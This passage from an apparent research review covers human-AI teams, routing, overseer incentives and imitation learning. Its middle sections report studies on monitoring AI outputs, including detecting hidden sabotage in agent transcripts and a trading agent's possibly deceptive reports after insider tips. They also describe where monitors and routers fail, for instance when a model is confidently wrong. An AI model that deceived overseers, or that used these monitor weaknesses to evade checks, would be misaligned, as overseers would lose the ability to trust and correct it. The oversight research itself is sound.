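With another patient, the AI might also detect a faint sign that the radiologist missed, with a likelihood ratio of 6. The AI would then report 86 per cent, and she should move to 67 per cent. The table adds what happens if she also underweights the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 is full weight, which means raising its likelihood ratio to the power 0.26. (They gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88, which the table rounds up to 1.)

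| | AI detects only the shadow | AI also detects the faint sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction | 50% | 86% |
| Radiologist before seeing it | 25% | 25% |
| Correct estimate afterwards | 25% | 67% |
| If she treats the AI as independent | 57% | 89% |
| If she also underweights it | 32% | 43% |

For the patient with only the shadow, underweighting the AI offsets most of the double counting. For the other patient, it overcorrects, and the radiologist thinks the disease is probably absent when it is probably present. A radiologist who makes both errors changes her mind when she should not, and changes it too little when the AI has found something new.

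Double counting also helps explain why mid-range predictions did harm. By the experts' standard, about 15 per cent of the cases were positive, so someone who treats a prediction of 30 per cent as independent will see it as evidence of disease. Radiologists raised their estimates on average after predictions between 20 and 60 per cent, whereas the researchers' ideal reasoner, who had the same information and allowed for the overlap, would have lowered them.

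In 22.5 per cent of assessments, treating the AI as independent pointed in the wrong direction, and the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error by 0.042. In another 25.1 per cent, it pointed in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it pointed in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and error rose by 0.032.

The evidence for these two errors is indirect. The researchers can't observe what a radiologist noticed in an image, so they infer it from the probabilities she stated without the AI. They also chose between models of her reasoning using a test they had not preregistered. However, the model with both errors reproduced the harm from middling predictions, while the ideal reasoner and a model with underweighting alone did not.

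Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when double counting makes people less accurate. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and $\hat\beta$ the weight she gives to the AI. If she ignores the overlap, improving a weak AI can make her less accurate when

$$\lambda > 1 - \hat\beta/2.$$

If she gives the AI's evidence full weight, this happens once she already has more than half of it. If she gives it a quarter of that weight, this happens only once she has more than 87 per cent. Distrust therefore protects people who double-count, and urging them to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse.

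Double counting can reduce accuracy only slightly, though. Suppose a person is right 75 per cent of the time and an AI has half of her evidence and nothing else. In Kong and colleagues' model, she would be right 73.9 per cent of the time if she gave the AI full weight and ignored the overlap. She could lose far more accuracy by failing to use an AI that has much more information than she does.

### Giving each case to one party

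Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given how radiologists actually use the AI, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This is a form of *routing*, which means choosing case by case whose answer counts. Here the AI's prediction determines the choice.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a condition. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed case cost less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists' share grows to 51 per cent, and they would read most of these cases without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a missed case cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21 per cent of cases alone, and radiologists would decide the rest with access to its predictions. The case for having radiologists and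 the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence, which training might reduce.

A drawback of this form of routing for oversight is that nobody uses the patient's history when the AI decides alone. This may do little harm on average if the AI decides only the cases where its predictions are reliable. But an agent that lacks a feature can be confidently wrong, as the simulator-trained car would be about a street with an ambulance on it. A rule that sends people only the cases where the agent's confidence is low would not send them that case.

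It is uncertain how far the conclusion extends beyond radiology. The AI in the experiment gave only a number for each condition, and Agarwal and colleagues say that their advice may not hold for generative AI. A system that accurately explained which parts of the image its prediction relied on might make the overlap easier to judge.

In an experiment on managing stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that a person and a language model did better together than either did alone. A conventional algorithm made a recommendation, which then went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The last arrangement scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent higher than the better of the other two, which scored 0.484. The comparison did not include a rule that chose between the person and the language model case by case.

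In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation between the work of AI systems and that of radiologists. Rajpurkar also said that the general medical AI needed to handle routine tasks and draft reports did not yet exist (Radiological Society of North America, 2025, announcing the editorial in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*).

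### Reminding people what the AI can't see

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, because the researchers had told them. Holstein and colleagues tested whether repeatedly reminding people what the AI lacks helps them combine the evidence better.

The researchers asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight features of each house and a model's predicted price. The researchers had withheld three of the features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but received no feedback on the last 12.

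One group received no prompts. Another group learned at the start which three features the model lacked. A third also saw those features highlighted for every house, with a message that the model did not have them.

The repeated prompts changed how people made their predictions. A formula based only on the model's prediction and the three missing features described the answers of people who saw them much better, with about half the squared error. The change came from people with a lot of experience browsing for homes, who otherwise tended to disregard the model's prediction. Less experienced people gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish when they saw repeated prompts.

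Accuracy did not improve significantly. Compared with the model, participants were closer to the true price by these amounts on average:

| Prompts | Average advantage over the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 |

Less experienced people did slightly worse when they received only the initial prompt. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have reduced these participants' trust in the model without showing them how to correct it.

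The main reason the prompts didn't help more is probably that people had already learned to use the missing features. There were only eight features, and the feedback showed when the model was wrong. Across all three groups, 80 per cent of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features when they described their method. Holstein and colleagues point out that prompts might help more when people have to search through hundreds of features or seldom learn the outcome.

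One participant assumed that the model had used average values for the features it did not receive, then adjusted the model's price up or down based on the actual values. This is close to the right method, but the averages have to be for houses that match on the features the model did receive. If nearly all recent houses have two bathrooms, a model that receives a house's age but not its number of bathrooms will in effect already include two bathrooms in its price for a recent house, so adding money for them would count them twice.

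Heating predicted house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the model's other features already provided most of the same information. The researchers found no sign that people double-counted it, and only 4 per cent said they had used it. But the experiment was a weak test of double counting, because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which gave people little reason to think it important.

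Hemmer and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their house-price experiment, described earlier, because they varied what people knew. People who saw a photograph that the model lacked estimated prices more accurately than people who did not see it. The researchers conclude that using differences in information is a workable way to build teams that outperform both of their members. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, every participant had the three extra features, and only the reminders differed. The two results are compatible, because new information can help even where reminders about existing information do not.

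Holstein and colleagues' participants always saw the model's prediction, so the experiment also can't show whether they did better than they would have without it. It shows only that they improved on a model that lacked three useful features.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Evidence from people's ordinary work is scarcer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who decide which calls to a child-maltreatment hotline need investigation. An algorithm gave them risk scores based on administrative records, and some of the scores were wrong. The workers also had information from the conversation with the caller, which the algorithm lacked.

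According to Holstein and colleagues' account of the study, the workers drew on other information rather than following the algorithm indiscriminately, and were more likely to avoid errors of omission, where a child needed help but the score suggested otherwise. This suggests that people can use private information to correct an AI system in a real job, without a researcher pointing that information out.

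The study can't show how much of the correction came from the calls, because workers may have recognised some of the wrong scores from records that the algorithm also used. Outcomes are also missing for calls that nobody investigated. In later interviews, hotline workers said they wanted the software to show more clearly which information the algorithm had.

Letting people overrule an algorithm also lets them act on their prejudices, and information that only one person has is harder for others to check. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that, compared with the algorithm alone, human discretion reduced disparities between groups in child welfare but may have increased them in criminal justice.

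### What the average across studies can tell

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Hemmer and colleagues also note that studies have rarely found teams that outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

A team can fail this comparison even if the AI helps people a great deal. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points. But participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, was more accurate alone than with a person. Trusting it the right amount would have recovered about 2.6 points. With a much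 weaker model, it would have made almost no difference.

The radiologists also gave the AI about a quarter of full weight. The tasks and methods differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that underweighting is not limited to doctors. The evidence for double counting is weaker outside radiology. Kong and colleagues had too little overlap in their data to estimate precisely whether people allowed for it.

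An average across many tasks also doesn't isolate the cases where the person has information that the AI lacks. The meta-analysis is a good reason not to assume that adding a person will help, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular person has something to add.

### Paying for attention when errors are rare

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong often enough to give people a reason to look closely. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that careful oversight becomes harder to motivate as an AI system improves. According to Wharton's summary of their reasoning, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, checking takes effort and nearly all of it goes into work that turns out to be correct, so an employer has to pay more to keep people vigilant.

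A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose checking one of the AI's decisions costs the overseer $1 of effort, and a careful check catches every failure. A failure that gets through costs the company $10,000. The company can't see whether she checks, so it pays a bonus for each case unless a failure gets through. If the AI fails with probability $p$, skipping the check saves her $1 but loses her the bonus $w$ with probability $p$. She will check only if

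$$p\,w \ge 1.$$

| How often the AI fails | Smallest bonus per case | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 |

In the last row, a check takes $1 of effort and prevents a $10 loss, so it is worth doing, but the company would have to pay $1,000 for it. According to Wharton, companies in this position may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

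The company could reduce this problem by paying one bonus for 1,000 cases without a missed failure, instead of paying by the case. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a bonus of about $1,580, or $1.58 a case, would be enough, because someone who ignored all the cases would probably be found out. But the rarer failures are, the longer the company has to wait to learn from an overseer's record whether she was careful. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about money and effort, whereas a nurse may check because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. This prediction about incentives needs testing on people who do this work.

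Bastani and Cachon recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. A known gap in the agent's information is one such predictable weakness. For example, a nurse who knows that the agent can't see skin can do a quick check for rashes, and she doesn't need to reread the record for a mistake that is almost never there.

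A company can also plant known errors to test whether overseers are paying attention, which means overseers see errors more often. This works best for material the company controls. For example, the company can easily insert a wrong dose into a draft prescription, but would find it much harder to arrange for a patient to have a rash.

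## How well do people and AI judge AI outputs together?

The X-ray and house-price experiments tested how people use an AI system's predictions. Three related studies from 2025 and 2026 had people and AI models judge AI output itself, for example by checking a chatbot's facts or deciding whether an agent's transcript contained sabotage. In these studies, the AI model is mostly a second overseer, not the agent.

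The researchers combined people and AI by routing, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for X-rays, and by *assistance*, in which the person sees material from the model before judging. The two methods can be used together, with a routing rule that chooses between the model's answer and an assisted person's.

### The most that routing could gain

Routing can correct the model only on items that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of such items the *opportunity*, $\Omega$. The *risk*, $R$, is the share of items that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. If $H$ and $A$ are 1 when the human and the AI are right, and 0 when they are wrong, then

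$$\Omega = P(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = P(H=0, A=1).$$

In their own study, the human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. The results for people without assistance and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The model alone was right on 65.3 per cent of items (49.8 + 15.5) and people alone on 62.5 per cent (49.8 + 12.7). A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either had it, and so score 78.0 per cent. Its gain over the model is the opportunity ($\Omega$, 12.7 points) and its gain over people is the risk ($R$, 15.5 points), so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$, here 12.7 points.

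A real router has to choose between the person's judgment and the model's without access to the correct answer. In this study, when only one of them was right, it was the person 45 per cent of the time. To be more accurate than the model alone, a router has to find a group of items where that share is above half.

The opportunity shrinks as the two parties' errors overlap more, for the same reason that two overseers with correlated errors miss more harmful acts. If their errors had been independent and their accuracies unchanged, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7 per cent.

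### Checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotes, and gave a verdict with its reasoning. It repeated this 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The researchers also recruited 475 people through an online platform to rate the sentences, and let them search the web.

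The routing rule used people's majority vote whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, which happened for 280 sentences.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing between them | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People found the 280 sentences harder than the rest, but the AI's accuracy dropped much further. Using people's answers for those sentences, about 15 per cent of the total, raised accuracy on them by 10.8 points and overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the cutoff on the same data they used to measure the gain, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

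They then gave nine groups of people a different form of assistance each and compared them with a group that had none. On the 280 sentences, only one form significantly improved average accuracy. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotes, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
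| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 per cent on sentences where the verdict was right. But it fell significantly below the unassisted level where the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters can assess for themselves a quote from a web page that they might not have found, but relying on a verdict means trusting the AI's judgement, which was weakest on these sentences.

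One group saw two AI arguments, one for each side. The arguments neither helped nor harmed them much, possibly because the text was so long that they ignored it.

In a follow-up, the majority vote of raters given search results and quotes was correct on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, which raised routing accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, routing accuracy reached 90.3 per cent without any assistance. By then, the quotes no longer had a detectable benefit, and people who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people who had no assistance. An organisation using this kind of assistance would need to keep testing it as its overseers gain experience.

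### A wider range of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. They left 300 out of the routing experiment because the AI model, GPT-5-mini, answered almost all of them correctly. They used 40 per cent of the other 1,586 to set the routing rules and the remaining 952 to test them.

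On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of lay people 49.9 per cent. The best routing rule scored 69.3 per cent, which is 0.4 points better than the AI, or about four more right answers out of 952. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is also compatible with no gain.

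The router had few opportunities to help, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The two accuracies imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28 per cent. So when only one of them was right, it was the person about a quarter of the time.

The AI's confidence was also little help in identifying those questions. In the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rules used the AI's answer on 93 to 99 per cent of questions.

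Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. On the 122 such questions in the test, individual people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent with this help, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from questions the AI had answered correctly.

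When the AI's first answer is right, a person only has to recognise it, which is usually easier than working it out. Otherwise, the right answer may be listed second or missing. The researchers found that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

Such assistance can make people more accurate without making them more useful to a router, because a person who repeats the AI's correct answer adds nothing to it.

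In a second method, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. On 16 questions about long texts, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. But the method got none of the 17 deception questions right. The AI had divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, so none of the smaller questions asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

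### Judging safety and deception

Rishub Jain, a joint first author of the fact-checking study, led both later studies, so the three are not independent replications. The newest and largest, by Shi and colleagues, has 3,957 items from eight datasets and 35,613 judgements from 416 people. People and models judged, among other things, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, and whether an agent had secretly done something harmful.

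The researchers excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70 per cent or more, because those would leave little room for improvement. The opportunity of 12.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate for everyday oversight, where the AI may be right far more often.

People complemented a model better than another model did. On the test items, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. A perfect router between the two models would have scored 74.9 per cent, while one between people and either model would have scored 78 or 79 per cent. People had this advantage even though they were slightly less accurate than either model.

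The cases where people and Sonnet disagreed show where each helped. Among some household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. In a set of reports by a trading agent that had received insider tips, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and Sonnet caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed.

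Some of the opportunity might disappear if the model had better instructions. In one dataset, each question asks which of four statements about a culture are true, and 93 per cent of the questions have exactly one true statement. Among the questions where Sonnet marked several statements as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 23. Telling the model that usually only one statement is true might fix many of its errors without human help.

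### How assistance reduced the opportunity

Shi and colleagues adapted both earlier forms of assistance. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence to make people less likely to defer to its top answer. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

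| Form of assistance | Model compared | People's accuracy overall | Their accuracy where the model was wrong | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 7% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 8% |

Where the model was right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed with candidate answers and rose with smaller questions, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors in both cases. With candidate answers, the highest accuracy a perfect router could reach falls from 78 per cent to about 72.

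For example, in one item a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and told its manager about the tips in its report. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and three people without assistance agreed. Sonnet's two candidate answers were "yes" (deceptive), with a rationale about obscuring the true basis for the trade, and "no", with a rationale about partial disclosure. All three people who saw these candidates answered "yes", though with less confidence than the unassisted group.

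Shuffling the candidates did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time in the deception dataset, and 16 per cent in a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so Sonnet's rationale may have persuaded them. With smaller questions, people often had little left to answer. In the culture dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the answers.

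These comparisons do not establish cause and effect, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The models were also stronger as judges than as assistants on two datasets, which contain 39 per cent of the items. They could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. This may help explain why candidate answers reduced people's accuracy by 26.3 points on the fact-finding questions. But assistance also reduced accuracy on detailed unsafe robot plans, where search was not an issue, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 and 84.9 per cent.

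Data processing can also make assistance seem more helpful than it is. In the culture dataset, the software that read people's answers at first rejected 25.8 per cent of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none from people who had smaller questions. Shi and colleagues found that this difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of smaller questions on that dataset, and they corrected it before the final analysis.

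### Why routing captured so little

Shi and colleagues tested 260 routing set-ups, each combining a dataset, a measure of the model's confidence, a way of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of people with a model. On average, the set-ups scored 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Even this overstates how well routing works, because the researchers counted whichever routing rule did best on the test data in each set-up.

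Some combinations helped. Across all the test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 67.0 for Sonnet alone. A perfect router would have scored 79.1 per cent, so the rule gained about one of the twelve available percentage points.

A router needs a signal that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure is 68 per cent for Gemini's stated confidence and 64 per cent for agreement among the three people.

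Rescaling a model's confidence doesn't necessarily solve this. If answers given 90 per cent confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time, changing the number to 70 makes it more accurate, but the answers may still be ranked in the same order, with the same wrong ones near the top.

In the most serious failures, the AI was confident but wrong. One measure of confidence was how many of the model's five answers agreed. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time while people were right, and the rule resolved ties in favour of the model. Fact-checking worked better because the AI was less accurate when it was less confident.

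Shi and colleagues also tried routing by subject matter. They gave a language model written instructions based on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, for example that people are better at recognising social manipulation. The model then read each question and chose between a person and an AI. Averaged across datasets, the results were statistically indistinguishable from using the AI alone or people alone. The patterns from one collection of tasks evidently did not transfer well to another.

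#### Looking inside the model

The routers described so far had access only to questions, answers and stated or calculated confidence. *White-box* routers can also use the model's internal calculations. Shi and colleagues tested four of them on Qwen3.5-9B, a model whose internals they could access:

- A *linear probe* reads the model's activations after it has answered and estimates whether the answer is right.
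- A *confidence adapter* is a small set of extra weights, trained to estimate from the question, the reasoning and the answer whether the answer is right.
- A *Bayesian adapter* runs the model with many slightly different versions of such extra weights and measures how much its predictions vary.
- A *question probe* reads the activations before the model answers and predicts whether a person would do better.

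The table gives the best result from any of the four, picked after the fact.

| Task | Qwen | People | Best white-box router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Fact-finding | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Deceptive messages | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
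| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| Unsafe robot tasks | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| Hidden sabotage | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |

The largest gain over the better single source was 3.8 points, on reasoning puzzles, where a perfect router would have gained 16.4. No method did best throughout. Some methods also relied heavily on one source; the question probe, for example, sent 95.8 per cent of items to people. When a method had no score for an item, Qwen's answer counted by default, so some results partly reflect that default.

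Limited evidence suggests that training helps with confident errors. In a separate analysis of sabotage transcripts from the earlier study, Qwen gave five identical answers on 62 per cent of items, so agreement among its answers often gave no warning of an error. The confidence adapter ranked a right answer above a wrong one 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for agreement. The adapter's score is still a weak signal for deciding when to override a model.

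### What each party could observe

In all three studies, people and AI mostly judged the same material. The fact-checkers and the AI rater checked the same sentences and could both search the web, though they may have found different pages. In the other two studies, people and AI judged the same questions and transcripts. The results therefore mainly concern differences in capability, and provide little evidence about what an overseer with a different sensor or private records could add.

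In the newest study, people and models may have had different access to the web. On two datasets, the models could search when they answered alone. People were told not to use outside help on the robot tasks, but the other instructions the researchers checked did not say whether people could search, and nobody knows how many did. Some of the opportunity may therefore come from different information, but the study can't separate this from different processing.

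In the dataset of preferred replies, the correct answers are the choices of the people who originally took part in the conversations. Shi and colleagues left out earlier parts of those conversations, so neither the raters nor the models could see everything the participants had seen. In one case, a user asked about the harmful effects of music, and one of two replies ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Sonnet wrote that this question was out of place without prior context, but the original participant had preferred that reply. The earlier messages would have shown whether the film had already come up.

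A test of complementary sensing would give that kind of context to only one party. Hemmer and colleagues did this for house prices by showing people a photograph that the model lacked. An oversight test might give people a conversation with the agent's user and give an AI overseer the agent's complete logs. Routing and assistance might then work differently. For example, a router could assign cases based on who has the relevant record instead of on confidence.

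### Overseers who can only rule answers out

All three studies asked people for a complete answer, but there may be nobody who can give one for a hard problem that spans several fields. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist only about her own field. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. In the paper's software example, a team reports that a fault is not in its part of the system.

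Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in her field. If she says yes, the evaluator learns the right answer; if she says no, the evaluator learns one wrong answer, drawn at random from the $K-1$ wrong ones.

These exclusions are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Let $A$ now stand for that accuracy, and let $r$ be the rate at which the system picks the excluded answer.

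1. When the AI is right, it never picks the excluded answer, because that answer is wrong.
2. When it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-A$, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong answers. The chance that this is the excluded one is $1/(K-1)$.
3. So $r = (1-A)/(K-1)$, and rearranging gives

$$A = 1-(K-1)\,r.$$

If an AI picks the excluded answer on 10 per cent of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent. Nobody has to know the right answer to any of the questions to make this estimate.

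The formula is reliable only if the specialist is chosen at random. If specialists volunteered only the most obviously wrong answers, an AI with 70 per cent accuracy might pick those answers just 2 per cent of the time, and the formula would put its accuracy at 94 per cent. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If 5 per cent of the answers they excluded were right, the same AI would pick an excluded answer 13 per cent of the time, and the formula would put its accuracy at 61 per cent.

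An exclusion contains less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one full answer takes

$$1+\frac{K-2}{A}$$

exclusions. For four options and 70 per cent accuracy, that is about 3.9. But a quarter of the specialists' replies will be "yes" and provide a full answer. Combining both kinds with the best weights, 400 replies are worth about 178 full answers.

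Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on language-model benchmarks, including medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates in place of ordinary accuracy to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents improved. The specialists differ in expertise and may all read the same case file. The same arithmetic would apply if they had different sensors and each could rule out one possible cause of a fault.

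The estimate applies to the AI's average accuracy, not to any one answer. With four options, a randomly chosen exclusion exposes only a third of the wrong answers. Asking the specialist whose field the AI's answer belongs to is a better way to check a particular answer, since she can reject it if it is wrong. Random exclusions are more useful for building a test in advance, because the same set can be used to measure the accuracy of any number of AI systems.

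## What happens when an agent learns from someone who sees more than it does?

People also oversee AI agents by teaching them. They demonstrate a task, correct an agent's attempts, or pick the better of two answers, and developers train the agent on the results. A teacher who observes more than the agent may act on something the agent can't observe, and then the agent can't learn to act as she does. If it imitates her, it learns her average behaviour over the states it can't tell apart.

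Suppose a traffic light is red 30 per cent of the time when a driver reaches it, and she always obeys it. An agent learns from recordings of her driving but cannot detect the light's colour, so every approach looks the same to it. The driver drives on in 70 per cent of them. If the agent copies her faithfully, it drives on 70 per cent of the time whatever the colour, and runs a red light on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of approaches. More recordings won't help, because they only make the estimate of 70 per cent more precise.

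The table compares the copy with other policies. The assumed penalties are 100 on average for running a red light, 1 for an unnecessary stop, and 0.2 for asking a passenger what colour the light is.

| What the agent does | Same choice as the driver | Runs a red light | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on at random 70% of the time (the copy) | 58% | 21% | 21.21 |
| Always drives on | 70% | 30% | 30.00 |
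| Always stops, then crosses when the road is clear | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Asks, then obeys the light | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Always stopping is far better than copying the driver, although it matches the driver's choices only about half as often. Asking is better still, but the recordings contain no examples of asking, because the driver could see the light and never needed to.

### The imitation gap

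Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the copy's the *imitation gap*. Write $f(s)$ for what the agent observes in state $s$. If the agent can learn any rule that depends only on its observation $o$, ordinary imitation training leads to

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right],$$

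which is the teacher's policy averaged over every state that looks like $o$ to the agent. When the action is a number, the average may be something the teacher never does. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know the speed limit and learns the expert's average speed, which may be too fast for a town and too slow for a motorway.

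In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent faces several doors. The first is worth 1 but needs a code, which the agent can only find by trial and error. The others are unlocked; one is worth 2 and the rest are worth −2. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and opens it. An agent trained to imitate the teacher can't tell which door that is, so it opens one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors, it earns −0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

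Even a small difference between what an agent and its teacher can see may matter. In a simulated search task, agents did almost as well as possible when their teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw slightly farther.

### When copying still works

Copying an expert does no harm if the hidden fact affects the expert's choice but not how well the choice turns out. For example, a driver might choose between two equally fast routes based on the song on the radio. An agent that can't hear the song picks a route at random and arrives just as soon. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for when copying works. Roughly, nothing hidden may influence both the expert's action and its result after accounting for what the agent observes. If the criterion fails, knowing only what causes what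 is not enough to guarantee a good copy, though detailed statistics about the expert's behaviour are sometimes enough.

The agent may also observe the same fact in another way. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes an agent that learns to drive from video and can't hear car horns. It can still copy the driver perfectly if its cameras, including those at the side, show everything the driver was responding to, because the horn then adds no information.

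The hidden fact may also become clear over time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history reveals the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes. An agent can usually recover from a wrong turn in a maze, but perhaps not from running a red light. The result also requires a suitable training method, because an agent that learns from its history can misread its own past actions.

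### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of her learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model picks box 1 at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because it was there whenever the expert picked box 1.

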